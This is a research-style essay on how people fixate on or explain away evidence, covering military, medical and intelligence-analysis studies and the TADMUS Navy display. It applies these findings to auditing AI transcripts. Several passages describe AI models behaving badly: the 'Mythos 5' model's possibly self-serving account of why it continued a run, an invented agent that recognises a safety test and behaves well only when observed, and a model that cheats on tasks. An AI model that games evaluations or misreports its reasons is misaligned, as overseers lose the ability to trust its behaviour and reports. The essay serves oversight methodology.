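The governor scenario was based on a real incident in Afghanistan. A provincial governor had supported the new government and had no record of drug trafficking or building militias, but official reports placed him with enemies of the United States more than once. He had also left town for two or three weeks, and gave a roundabout answer when an officer confronted him. In the real incident, most Americans at first concluded that he was hostile, but he was trying to improve relations between the factions in his province.

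The bus scenario described the Kosovo incident up to the collapse in ridership. Sieck, Peluso and colleagues had already published its results separately in *Basic Questioning Strategies for Making Sense of a Surprise* (2004). They looked for two questions that would lead towards the answer: why the students had stopped riding, and whether somebody else was making the decision.

| | Civilians (20) | Trained, no field experience (23) | Field experience (17) |
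|---|---|---|---|
| **Governor scenario** | | | |
| Initial confidence (0–100) | 53 | 69 | 71 |
| Average number of explanations considered | 1.15 | 0.78 | 1.41 |
| Considered that he might be pro-American | 50% | 17% | 47% |
| Questioned the evidence that he was hostile | 45% | 65% | 77% |
| Wanted to suspend judgment | 30% | 57% | 59% |
| Mentioned Afghan culture | 5% | 22% | 53% |
| **Bus scenario** | | | |
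| Asked why the students had stopped riding | 10% | 4% | 29% |
| Asked whether someone else was deciding | 5% | 9% | 29% |

The most worrying results are in the middle column, for people with training but no field experience. They were almost as confident as the experienced group, yet they considered the fewest explanations and were the least likely to think the governor might be friendly. The groups differed in more than training, so the course may not have caused this. Still, an organisation that trains AI auditors in a classroom should check whether they become more confident without becoming more open to alternatives.

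Experience did little to help participants find the right answer. Only about three of the 60 suggested that the governor was being pragmatic, the category that contained the true explanation. Experienced participants were more sceptical of the evidence against him. Their scepticism happened to be right in this case, but it might have misled them if he had been hostile. Only about a quarter of all participants questioned the evidence in his favour.

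In the bus scenario, 73% of participants recognised the fall in ridership as the main problem, regardless of experience. Five of the 17 experienced participants asked each key question, compared with three of the other 43. Only three participants suggested that families were deciding, and experience made no difference here either. Experience seems to have improved the questions people asked about the anomaly, but not their guesses at the answer. Good questions are useful only if someone can go and find the answers, as the commander's teams did when they returned to the students.

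Sieck and colleagues connect this to a 1993 study by the psychologist Kevin Dunbar, in which people used a simulated laboratory to try to discover how genes control other genes. Participants started with a wrong hypothesis and ran experiments that contradicted it. Those who kept trying to support the hypothesis never found the mechanism, while those who made it their goal to explain the unexpected result tended to find it. Dunbar later observed working biologists and found that experienced ones gave up their hypotheses more readily, but very experienced ones sometimes went too far and discarded good data that supported their hypotheses.

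### Explaining away the evidence

Phillips and Battaglia describe Joe, a trainee pilot who got lost over Ohio. The first town he passed looked too large to be the one on his map, and he assumed it had grown. The runway at the first airport pointed 20 or 30 degrees away from the direction he expected, but this didn't bother him. About half an hour into the flight, a second runway was more than 45 degrees off. Joe began to suspect he was lost, so he checked his instruments, which showed him on course.

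Then he noticed trees below. His route was supposed to cross flat land, and he knew that farmers had cleared the flat land in Ohio. Even so, he wasn't sure until he reached the Ohio River and could compare its bends with the map. He was 30 to 40 miles too far east. His directional gyroscope had been wrong by about 20 degrees.

Each excuse was plausible by itself, and Joe never had to consider them all together. His one deliberate check was also poor, because he consulted the same equipment that had misled him. The river was better evidence because its position did not depend on the gyroscope. The July reviewers of the Mythos 5 transcript made a similar mistake when they relied on the model's own account.

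People can also explain away a correct answer because of who delivers it. In the real Afghan incident, a junior officer from another unit reported in August that the governor intended to keep meeting everyone with a stake in the region. This explanation was essentially right, but the officer responsible for the area gave it little weight. He accepted it later that month, when a senior leader he trusted met the governor and came to the same view.

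Explaining away data can be reasonable, since some data are wrong. It becomes fixation when someone keeps a frame despite evidence that should have overturned it. A simulated medical emergency suggests that considering too many possibilities can be just as harmful as fixation, although earlier research on fixation in medicine generally recommended considering more.

### Fixation and aimless switching in the operating room

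*The Dynamics of Diagnosing* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2008) summarises Jenny Rudolph's study of 39 advanced anaesthesia residents in a realistic simulated operating room, with a computer-controlled mannequin as the patient. Each resident took over the anaesthesia of a 29-year-old woman who urgently needed her appendix removed. Her blood oxygen soon began to fall because mucus had partly blocked the breathing tube. Asthma, a collapsed lung and too little paralysing drug were also plausible causes, but there was evidence against each. Treating the wrong cause brought no lasting improvement.

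Rudolph sorted the residents into four groups based on what they said and did. Stalled residents struggled to form any diagnosis. Fixated residents quickly chose a plausible but wrong diagnosis and kept returning to it, often repeating the same treatment. A third group jumped between diagnoses without properly testing any, which Rudolph called diagnostic vagabonding. Adaptive residents worked through several treatments and tests for a diagnosis and moved on if these failed.

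| | Stalled | Fixated | Vagabonding | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 2 | 11 | 17 | 9 |
| Cleared the airway | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Different diagnoses considered | 1.5 | 3.8 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| Different treatment steps for a diagnosis | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Times they considered their favourite diagnosis | 3.0 | 10.0 | 5.4 | 5.9 |

*The last three rows are averages.*

More residents wandered between diagnoses than got stuck on one. The vagabonding group considered more possibilities than the adaptive group, but nobody in it solved the problem. Rudolph defined the groups partly by how residents moved through diagnoses and treatments, so the differences in the lower rows are unsurprising. The difference in outcomes is more informative. But the study covered only residents in one simulated case, and the proportions could be quite different among experienced anaesthetists.

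Morrison and colleagues built a mathematical model to explain how the same reasoning process could produce these patterns. In it, doctors act, interpret the results and develop an alternative diagnosis, all at the same time. The more plausible they find their leading diagnosis, the less weight they give to new evidence. An earlier version, Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll (2007), in *Modeling the Dynamics of Time-pressured Diagnostic Sensemaking*, gives the formula:

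w = (1 − p)^k

Here p is the plausibility of the leading diagnosis, from 0 to 1, and w is the weight on new evidence. The exponent k sets how strongly existing belief shuts evidence out. The doctor's belief then moves towards a value that mixes the evidence with certainty that the diagnosis is right:

target = w × evidence + (1 − w)

The evidence is also a number between 0 and 1. It starts in the middle and moves towards 0 for a wrong diagnosis or 1 for a correct one as the doctor completes more tests.

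In the 2008 simulations, setting k to 1 produced fixation and setting it to 0.15 produced vagabonding. Suppose a doctor's leading diagnosis has a plausibility of 0.8. With k at 1, new evidence has a weight of only 0.2, and the target for the doctor's belief can never be lower than the present belief. Contrary evidence can therefore slow the growth of a mistaken belief but cannot reverse it. With k at 0.15, the weight is about 0.79 and belief follows the evidence closely.

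Evidence takes time to produce, so a doctor who follows it closely can abandon the correct diagnosis before confirming it. In the simulations, the correct diagnosis was always the fourth one the doctor considered. The vagabonding doctor reached it but had not run enough tests to confirm it when a fifth began to look more attractive, and so dropped it. Doctors who acted faster got confirming evidence before the fifth could displace it. Moderate confidence also helped by keeping the doctor on one diagnosis long enough to test it.

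Morrison and colleagues conclude that training people to avoid fixation may make them more likely to vagabond. Their model shows how this could happen, but they fitted it to the patterns Rudolph had already observed, acknowledge that other models could reproduce the same behaviour, and did not test any training. If they are right, an oversight tool that keeps suggesting new explanations for a transcript could leave an auditor with six possibilities and no evidence to choose between them, particularly if each check takes hours.

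### The dispute over early commitment

Many researchers advise people to delay forming a hypothesis. Commoncog quotes the psychologist Raymond Nickerson, who suggested in a review of confirmation bias that knowing about it might make people "a little cautious about making up one's mind quickly". Intelligence agencies teach structured techniques that make analysts consider alternatives for a similar reason.

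Klein and colleagues argue that this advice misunderstands how people notice problems. A frame produces specific expectations, and an observer without them is unlikely to be surprised. They also argue that people often cannot look for contrary evidence until they have a competing frame to guide the search. In one of their examples, a neonatal nurse noticed that a baby was unusually limp in her mother's arms, although the monitors and blood pressure were normal. Over the next two and a half hours, the nurse noted grey skin, undigested food and more pauses in breathing, and laboratory tests later confirmed an infection. The nurse tested the first explanation, that the baby was doing well, by gathering evidence for a second.

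This is a good account of how skilled people catch their own errors, but Commoncog takes it too far. The essay claims that confirmation bias does not exist and that people who kept an open mind did worse than experts in almost every natural setting the researchers examined. Sieck and colleagues' results are less clear-cut. In the governor experiment, 59% of experienced participants wanted to suspend judgment, about twice the proportion of civilians, although the two coders agreed on this category only 56% of the time. Experienced participants also considered more explanations than the trained novices, but they were no less confident, and Sieck and colleagues describe the evidence on whether experts resist fixation as "quite mixed". The analysts who started with misleading articles are also a problem for Commoncog's claim. They reached distorted conclusions, whether or not we call the way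 a frame guided their searches a bias.

Klein's practical advice is more moderate. Farnam Street's *streetlights and shadows*, a summary of his book of that name, gives his replacement for the warning against jumping to conclusions: "Speculate, but test your speculations instead of committing to them." The adaptive residents did much the same. They considered five diagnoses on average rather than committing to the first, but stayed with a diagnosis long enough to try several treatments.

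Early speculation is therefore safest when it leads to a prediction that someone can check soon. If the Mythos 5 run was a misunderstanding, clearer signs of a real network should have changed what the model did. The investigators' later reruns counted against that explanation. The July reviewers could have formed their explanation just as quickly and still run that test before publishing.

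## The Navy display built after the Vincennes shootdown

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner was on a routine trip from Bandar Abbas to Dubai and, according to *Reflections on the Shootdown of Flight 655*, was following a designated commercial airway. The crew of the Vincennes thought it was an F-14 fighter descending to attack them, but the ship's data recordings later showed that it had been climbing.

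The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, according to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Intelligence reports had warned of an attack that weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airfield. Soon after the airliner took off, a crew member picked up a military identification signal and announced an F-14. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because his equipment kept monitoring the airfield until he adjusted it by hand. One officer suggested the aircraft might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the identification.

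The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Shortly before that decision, the petty officer who relayed tactical information began reporting that the aircraft was losing altitude. The figures on his own screen would have shown it rising steadily. Three others agreed with him, though perhaps not independently, and the officer advising the captain on air defence passed the reports on without checking the readout in front of him. A psychiatrist and a physiologist who assisted the investigation suggested that this was "scenario fulfillment", in which someone already sure of what is happening rejects data that don't fit.

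Senior officers disagreed about how much the error mattered. General George Crist, who had ordered the investigation, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that this report alone would have been decisive, since the aircraft was getting closer and had not answered warnings. But he also criticized the large screens in front of the captain, which could not show altitude in real time, and wanted the Navy to look for a way to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

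The Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. Its researchers also considered the opposite mistake. In 1987, the captain of USS Stark had decided that an approaching aircraft was no threat, and the aircraft then attacked, killing dozens of his crew. A display that only made officers slower to fire would not have helped the Stark's crew, even if it might have saved Flight 655.

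### Feature matching and story generation

The researchers designed their display for the ship's commanding officer and the tactical action officer, who share combat decisions. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) describes an earlier analysis of how such officers think, based on 14 real incidents. Of the 183 decisions in those incidents, 103 were judgments about what was going on. Officers reached about 87% of these judgments by feature matching and the other 13% by story generation.

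Feature matching, the first step in a recognition-primed decision, means comparing the present situation with patterns remembered from experience. Story generation means building a causal explanation, which people do when facts are missing or seem to contradict each other. The idea comes from Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie's research on jurors, who arranged the evidence into a narrative and chose the verdict that matched it. In their theory, confidence in a story depends on how much of the evidence it covers, how coherent it is, whether it is the only plausible story, and how well it fits one of the available verdicts.

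*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996), the main paper on the display, gives nearly the same split, 87% and 12%, but describes it as a share of the information exchanges involved in assessing the situation. (This Morrison was a Navy researcher, not the co-author of the anaesthesia model.) These percentages measure how often officers used each kind of reasoning, not how much depended on it. Thirteen per cent of 103 judgments is about 13, or roughly one for each incident, and that one may have decided whether the ship fired.

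An aircraft's features sometimes don't show whether it is hostile, because friendly and hostile aircraft share them. Officers generally regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as no threat and one below 10,000 feet as more of a threat, but many aircraft fly in between. Flight 655 was at about 13,000 feet when the Vincennes fired. According to Hutchins and colleagues, about a dozen variables bear on an aircraft's identity and intent, and two or three of them are not enough to determine either with certainty. Whether a variable is rising or falling can reveal more than a single reading, which is why the false reports that Flight 655 was descending were so damaging.

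### What went wrong with the existing displays

The researchers first tested experienced officers on simulated versions of the existing displays. Six pairs of officers each worked through four scenarios of about 25 minutes. Each scenario included 11 to 14 contacts of interest (a contact, or track, is an aircraft or ship that the system is following). The officers made an average of 14 tactically significant errors, meaning errors that could cost lives or cause serious political embarrassment. On average, they carried out only half the actions their rules of engagement required.

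Most errors were omissions, such as failing to take defensive measures when an aircraft was close enough to launch a missile. Officers confused track 7003 with track 7033, forgot whether they had already warned an aircraft, and misremembered whether it was climbing or descending. The Vincennes crew had made this last error, and the officers repeated it in a laboratory where nobody was in danger. Some officers also kept their first assessment of a contact throughout the scenario, regardless of new information. Others judged a contact by old intelligence or by what a similar one had done.

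Hutchins and colleagues attribute many of the omissions to the limits of memory and attention. The scenarios were deliberately stressful, so the error rate is weak evidence of how often errors occur on an ordinary watch. The errors still gave the designers a clear target, because a computer can easily store an aircraft's past altitudes and keep a list of the warnings already sent.

### The modules and the reasoning they support

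The designers wanted the display to help officers make decisions without deciding for them. In *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison distinguish command displays, which tell users what to do, from status displays, which show what is known about the situation. They preferred status displays because an officer who receives an instruction to fire still has to work out the reasons for it. Officers who tried early versions had also asked for access to the raw data.

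| Module | What it shows | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Track summary | Current speed, course, altitude and other data for one contact, with the system's own threat assessment | Quick identification |
| Track profile | The contact's altitude and distance over time, with the range of its weapons and the ship's | Feature matching |
| Comparison to norms | Coloured squares that mark whether each value fits a typical threat or non-threat | Feature matching |
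| Response manager | Planned actions, the earliest and latest point for each, and which ones the crew has taken | Recalling the response that goes with a familiar situation |
| Basis for assessment | Evidence for and against an assessment, missing information and assumptions | Story generation |
| Priority list and alerts | The contacts that need attention, in order of urgency | Dividing attention between contacts |

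With the older displays, an officer could tell that a contact at 10,000 feet was descending fast only by remembering that it had been at 14,000 feet a minute earlier and subtracting. The track profile shows the descent as a falling line, though the officer still decides what the pattern means. The module replays a contact's history whenever the officer selects it, and outlines of weapon ranges show whether either side could hit the other.

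The "basis for assessment" panel takes a possible conclusion, such as that a contact is a threat, and lists the evidence for and against it, what is still unknown, and the assumptions an officer must accept to believe it. One assumption might be that the aircraft is carrying a weapon, which the officer could check by sending a friendly aircraft to look. The officer can also switch to the conclusion that the contact is harmless and see what that would require. The designers hoped this would make officers less likely to settle on an early explanation and overlook the evidence against it.

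The assumptions are probably the most useful part of the panel for people who review AI transcripts. A similar panel for the Mythos 5 case could have shown the verdict of a misunderstanding and, under it, the assumption that the model had described its own beliefs accurately.

The panel works from a fixed set of possible conclusions, so it cannot show an explanation its designers left out. It also depends on correct data. On the Vincennes, it would probably have listed the stray military signal as evidence of a threat, and an officer would have had to weigh that against the aircraft's climb.

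The track profile would have been more useful there. A rising line would have contradicted the reports of a descent at a glance, even to officers who had no doubts and so no reason to look for contrary evidence. A display designed for recognition can therefore also help people notice that they are wrong, if it shows the feature that distinguishes the two explanations.

### The trial

Morrison and colleagues tested the display with eight expert teams in a simulated combat information centre. Each team worked through four scenarios, two with the new display alongside the existing system and two with the existing system alone. The researchers varied the order between teams. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions with many contacts, little time and much ambiguity about who was hostile. Teams first trained on both systems and ran two practice scenarios.

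At set points in each scenario, the researchers asked the officers which contacts concerned them most and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. Teams with the display identified significantly more of the critical contacts at the early and middle points. There was no difference at the late point, perhaps because the dangerous contacts had become obvious by then. Recognizing them early is still valuable because it leaves a commander with more options.

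Teams with the display were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. The number of contacts they warned or illuminated with fire-control radar did not change. These steps are provocative, and several experts argued that a commander who understands the situation well might reasonably hold back from them. If so, the measure is hard to interpret, because a confused commander might also hold back.

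The best evidence that the display itself made the difference comes from what the teams said to each other. About a fifth of their communications were attempts to clarify something. With the display, teams needed less clarification about speed, altitude, electronic signals and the identity of contacts, which it showed. They needed just as much clarification about where a contact was on the map, which was on a separate screen, and about how contacts had responded to warnings, which the display did not show. If officers had just tried harder because they had a new system, they would probably have needed less clarification about these things too.

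The paper does not report how many friendly or neutral aircraft teams fired on by mistake, although that error led to the programme. Prompt defensive action is good when the threat is real, but the Vincennes crew also acted promptly, against an airliner that posed no threat. The paper's summary says the display also increased confidence and reduced workload, but the paper gives no measurements of either.

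### Which parts of the display helped

The researchers lacked the resources to test the modules separately, so the trial cannot show whether the gains came from the track profile, the evidence panel or something else. The only evidence on individual modules comes from what officers looked at and what they said afterwards. Observers recorded each officer's attention once a minute, and officers were using the display in 66% of the samples. The officers mostly looked at the track summary, the track profile and the response manager, all of which support quick decisions.

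Officers used the basis for assessment panel less, but said it helped substantially when the data conflicted and they had time to read it. They also rated it highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft. Low use is not necessarily a fault, because the panel was designed for a kind of reasoning that officers seldom need. It's harder to know whether they opened it when they needed it. Officers who notice a conflict in the data have a reason to consult the panel, but the Vincennes crew had not noticed one and might have left it unopened.

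Morrison and colleagues suggest that the panel would especially help less experienced officers. This is plausible, because novices have fewer patterns to match, but the trial included only expert teams. Novices might also have more trouble judging which listed item deserves the most weight.

The comparison to norms panel did the pattern matching for the user. Officers disliked it and did not use it as intended, so the designers dropped it from the next version. Hutchins and colleagues report that officers did like one of its features, a readout of electronic signals that saved them from asking a colleague. Officers seem to have wanted the data but not the matching. Morrison and colleagues observed that officers judge a contact in the context of other contacts and events, which a row of coloured squares for a single aircraft leaves out. An AI oversight tool that scores each transcript for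 its resemblance to known misbehaviour could have a similar problem if reviewers cannot see what the model was doing in related runs.

Officers also asked to be able to override the system's threat assessments and priorities. They tended to reach an intermediate conclusion about a contact, such as its priority, and then use that conclusion to interpret further data. If the system's assessment differed from theirs, the rest of the display no longer matched their reasoning. An override solves this problem, but makes it easier for an officer to remove a correct warning.

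### Combining the display with training

Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1998) wrote in *Implications of Decision Making Research for Decision Support and Displays*, a later account of the same trial, that significant work remained in learning how to design such systems and train people to use them. Johnston, Paris and Smith, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, set out a plan for the programme's final experiment. Eight six-person teams would receive the display and training in decision-making and teamwork, and eight others would use only the standard system. The participants were students at the Navy's school for surface warfare officers, so the experiment would also test the display with less expert users.

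Comparing these two groups could show whether the display and training worked in combination, but could not separate their effects. Five more teams had used the display without training in 1998, mainly to refine the procedure. The researchers also planned to track the tactical action officer's eye movements, which would record module use in far more detail than an observer's note once a minute.

Johnston and colleagues found that the display could also be used for training. After a practice session, an instructor could replay the scenario and pause at a difficult moment, such as when an aircraft is close enough to fire on the ship but still in its own country's airspace, where the rules do not allow a warning. The instructor could then show the team what had really been happening. Officers seldom get such quick and clear feedback on their judgments during real patrols.

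### Decision-centred design

Decision-centred design is a more general method for building tools around expert judgment. Militello (2026), in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, describes it as designing for difficult decisions and unexpected situations rather than routine operations. Designers interview experts about real incidents and identify a few key decisions rather than document every mental step in the job. They then use incidents to test whether the tool helps with those decisions. A designer following this method would focus less on how often officers match features or build stories than on cases like an unidentified aircraft at 13,000 feet.

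Militello led a project that used the method to help primary care doctors manage colorectal cancer screening. Interviews and observations showed that doctors first needed to know whether a patient was due for routine screening or under surveillance because of earlier findings. This determined what else they looked up and how they discussed the tests. The information was scattered across the electronic record, so doctors often asked the patient instead, although patients were unreliable about their own history. The team built an application that gathered the relevant data into one view, with a timeline of past tests and links to the full reports.

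Ten clinicians then worked through mock cases with the application and with the ordinary record. With the application, they finished 29% faster, opened an average of 3.5 screens instead of 10.5, and reported much less mental effort. Their average accuracy score rose from 7.0 to 9.2. This test was more direct than the Navy's in one way, because the researchers measured accuracy and effort as well as speed. But the questions were about what the patient's data showed, so the study showed that clinicians found and understood the facts more easily. It did not measure whether real patients got more appropriate screening.

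Interviews about past incidents are less helpful when the work is about to change, so Militello and her colleagues combined them with other methods, including computer models of the work, to design for systems that do not yet exist. In a nine-month project for the US Army, they studied how many crew members future helicopters would need if automation took over more of the flying. They concluded that complex attack and reconnaissance missions would still need a full crew, but that a smaller crew would probably be feasible for predictable missions such as resupply.

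Designers of AI oversight tools have a similar problem, since auditors have worked with earlier models and the next one may misbehave in ways they haven't seen. Militello acknowledges that the combined method is labour-intensive. That is a serious drawback when developers release new models every few months.

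## Intelligence analysts trained to look for contrary evidence

The Navy's evidence panel could show an officer the case against an assessment only if the officer opened it. Intelligence agencies have tried to make looking for contrary evidence routine by teaching analysts disconfirmation, which means searching for evidence against the current interpretation. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) reports that a US law made structured techniques of this kind compulsory in 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the invasion of Iraq. One of the best known is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which a US government handbook calls "a highly effective technique" without citing any evidence for this.

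### When contrary evidence is worth looking for

The idea that people neglect contrary evidence owes much to a number puzzle that Peter Wason published in 1960. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) describes a typical version. People learn that the sequence 2-4-6 follows a rule, and try to discover the rule by proposing other sequences. The experimenter tells them whether each one fits. Someone who suspects "numbers that go up by two" usually proposes a sequence such as 1-3-5, and is told that it fits. But the rule is any three ascending numbers, so every sequence that goes up by two will fit, and the person becomes surer of a wrong answer. Proposing 1-2-3 would expose the mistake, because it breaks the suspected rule but fits the real one.

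Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that it is often sensible to try cases where you expect a "yes", which they called positive testing. Positive testing failed in Wason's puzzle because the suspected rule was narrower than the real one. If the real rule had been "even numbers that go up by two", the suspected rule would have been too broad, and trying 1-3-5 would have shown this at once.

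Positive testing is also efficient when the behaviour is rare. Suppose an AI auditor has 1,000 tasks and suspects that a model cheats on 20 of them, all of one type. The model does cheat on 20 tasks, but only ten of them are among those the auditor suspects. Checking a suspected task has a 50% chance of revealing honest work, which contradicts the theory, while checking one of the other 980 has about a 1% chance of revealing a cheat. An auditor who wants to find out quickly that the theory is wrong should therefore start with the suspected tasks. The auditor still has reason to check the others, because only they can show that the theory is too narrow.

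Choosing what to test is separate from weighing the result, so a person can run positive tests and still take a "no" seriously. Confirmation bias does more harm when people play down contrary evidence they already have, and most trials of ACH have looked for this.

### Diagnosticity and Bayes' rule

Diagnosticity is how much more likely a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows what to do with it. For two hypotheses H1 and H2 and a piece of evidence E, the rule in its odds form is:

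P(H1 | E) / P(H2 | E) = [P(H1) / P(H2)] × [P(E | H1) / P(E | H2)]

The left side is the odds after seeing the evidence. The first bracket is the odds beforehand, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which measures diagnosticity.

Karvetski and Mandel's *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (2020) includes an example about a graffiti suspect who is either a street artist or a gang member. A background check gives a 75% chance that he is a street artist, so the odds are 3 to 1. An informant who is right 55% of the time then says that he is a street artist. The likelihood ratio is 0.55/0.45, or about 1.2, which raises the odds to about 3.7 to 1. A second informant, who is right 95% of the time, says that he belongs to a gang. The likelihood ratio for "street artist" is now 0.05/0.95, or 1/19, so the odds fall to about 0.19 to 1, which is a 16% chance that he is a street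 artist.

An informant who is right half the time has a likelihood ratio of 1, so even a hundred reports from such informants would leave the odds unchanged. Weak evidence, however, accumulates. Five items with a ratio of 1.5 together multiply the odds by about 7.6 if they are independent, but five reports that repeat one rumour count as only one.

By this measure, Mythos 5's remark that the internet was probably simulated had low diagnosticity, because a model looking for a reason to continue might have been just as likely to write it as one that had honestly misunderstood.

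### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, step by step

Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, developed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). The CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) collects articles he wrote between 1978 and 1986, and its chapter on ACH criticises the way most analysts work. They choose the most likely answer by intuition, check whether the evidence fits it, and stop if it does. Fire commanders choose actions in much the same way. Heuer objects that most of the evidence for a favourite explanation usually fits its rivals too.

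An invented case shows how the eight steps work. An AI agent has passed a safety test in which it could have hidden a mistake by deleting a log file. An auditor has to decide why it passed.

The first step is to list the possible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who see the problem differently. The auditor lists three:

- The agent behaves well, and would leave the log alone in real use too.
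- The agent recognised the test, and would otherwise have behaved worse.
- The test is faulty. The agent did delete logs, but the scoring missed it.

The wording matters because the hypotheses should exclude one another, and an agent that recognised a test could have behaved well anyway. Heuer also separates disproved hypotheses, which have evidence against them, from unproven ones, which only lack support and should stay on the analyst's list. His example is deception, since a competent deceiver leaves little evidence of it. The auditor should therefore keep the second hypothesis even if nothing yet suggests that the agent noticed the test.

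In the second step, the analyst lists the evidence, including their own assumptions. For each hypothesis, they ask what they would expect to see if it were true and whether any of that is missing. For example, when an analyst is judging whether an enemy will attack, the preparations it has not made may be more informative than those it has.

In the third step, the analyst fills in a matrix row by row, judging how well each item of evidence fits every hypothesis. Heuer suggests marking the fit with pluses and minuses or, for more precision, with the probability of seeing the item if the hypothesis were true. The matrix below shows both.

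| Evidence | Behaves well | Recognised the test | Test is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent passed all 50 runs | + (0.9) | + (0.9) | + (0.9) |
| Its written reasoning never mentions a test | + (0.9) | − (0.6) | + (0.9) |
| Another model, trained to delete logs, failed the test | + (0.8) | + (0.8) | − − (0.1) |
| The agent failed 10 of 50 runs after researchers removed signs of a test | − − (0.1) | + (0.6) | − − (0.1) |

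In the fourth step, the analyst rewords the hypotheses if necessary and moves evidence with no diagnostic value to a separate list. The auditor would move the first row, the 50 passes, to that list because all three hypotheses predict them equally well, even though the auditor may have thought they were the best evidence of good behaviour.

In the fifth step, the analyst works down the columns and tries to reject hypotheses. The hypothesis with the fewest minuses is probably the most likely. Here "recognised the test" has one, "behaves well" has two and "test is faulty" has four. Heuer calls this a rough ranking and insists that the analyst make the decision rather than simply accept the matrix's result.

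The sixth step is to ask what would happen if the most important evidence were wrong. The ranking depends on the evidence in the last row, which is six times as likely under "recognised the test" as under "behaves well". But the researchers' changes may also have made deleting the log more tempting. If that raises the probability of this evidence under "behaves well" from 0.1 to 0.3, the ratio drops to 2, and the auditor should compare the two versions of the test before going further. The last two steps are to report how likely all the hypotheses are, and to name future observations that would change the conclusion, such as a deleted log in real use.

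Counting minuses can give a different answer from Bayes' rule because the count leaves out the starting odds, or base rates. If the auditor starts with equal odds, the last three rows make recognition four times as likely as good behaviour (2/3 × 1 × 6). But if experience with similar agents puts the starting probabilities at 80% for good behaviour and 10% for each of the other explanations, the odds of recognition against good behaviour start at 1 to 8. The same three rows raise them to 1 to 2, so good behaviour is still the better explanation.

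The scoring rule also ignores supporting evidence. Mandel and colleagues give the example of a hypothesis with four strongly consistent items of evidence and one strongly inconsistent one. It scores −2 and ranks below a hypothesis with almost nothing for or against it, which scores −1. They suspect the rule comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that evidence can refute a theory but never prove it. Popper was writing about universal claims such as "all swans are white", which one black swan refutes. Claims about a particular event or transcript are rarely so easy to refute.

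### What the trials found

Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, ran the first trial of ACH, comparing it with less formal analysis. The Federation of American Scientists (2006) reported that he had found significant advantages, but Cheikes and colleagues describe his results as mixed because the method helped analysts with one problem but not another.

Cheikes and colleagues then ran their own trial, better known from its 2008 journal version, with Paul Lehner as first author. The 24 participants worked for a research company, and half had experience as intelligence analysts. They considered three explanations for a 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa: a crewman had rammed the powder too hard, friction had caused a spark, or a sailor had planted a device. They read 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds and stated their confidence in each explanation after every round. Twelve participants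 filled in an ACH matrix as they read, while the others rated the evidence only at the end.

The researchers measured bias as the correlation between a participant's confidence in an explanation and how strongly they thought the next round of evidence supported it. Participants gave contrary evidence less weight than evidence for the explanation they preferred, but very rarely read it as favourable. Among people without analytic experience, the correlation was much lower with ACH (0.19) than without it (0.77). Among experienced analysts, it was 0.30 with ACH and 0.18 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These subgroups contained only five or seven people each, and the statistical test treated several ratings from the same person as independent.

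ACH also did not make participants more willing to abandon their first choice. Nobody has established the cause of the explosion, so the trial could not show whether ACH made anyone more accurate.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, describe a later trial in which the task had a known answer. The participants were 50 trainee and junior analysts at a British intelligence organisation. Half of them, chosen at random, received half a day of ACH training before the test. All 50 had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew the size of each tribe and how common 12 features, such as speaking a certain language, were in each. A separate article by Mandel and colleagues reports the probabilities the same analysts gave afterwards.

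Bayes' rule gives a 46% chance that the man is a Conda, 31% Dengo, 15% Bango and 8% Acanda. The 12 features alone would put the Acanda slightly ahead, but the Acanda's base rate is only 5% of the population, which makes them the least likely of the four.

| | ACH (25) | No ACH (25) |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Used the base rates | 12% | 52% |
| Took diagnosticity into account | 80% | 32% |
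| Checked how far the conclusion depended on key assumptions | 60% | 4% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own workings | 64% | 100% |
| Total probability given to the four tribes (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the evidence | 0.68 | 0.17 |

*Some percentages for the group without ACH exclude analysts whose answers were incomplete. The fifth row covers 16 of them.*

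Analysts trained in the method were much better at recognising useful evidence, but no better at reaching the right answer. The untrained group did better on total probability and average error, though neither difference was statistically significant. Confirmation bias was uncommon even without the training. Only four untrained analysts and one trained analyst relied solely on supporting evidence, and most in both groups counted evidence for and against.

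Trained analysts may have gained little because they had no sound way to combine what they had noticed. Untrained analysts who judged usefulness well also tended to make smaller errors, but this relationship was almost absent in the trained group. An oversight tool could ask reviewers how likely each item of evidence is under each hypothesis, which the matrix seems to help them judge, and have software do the multiplication.

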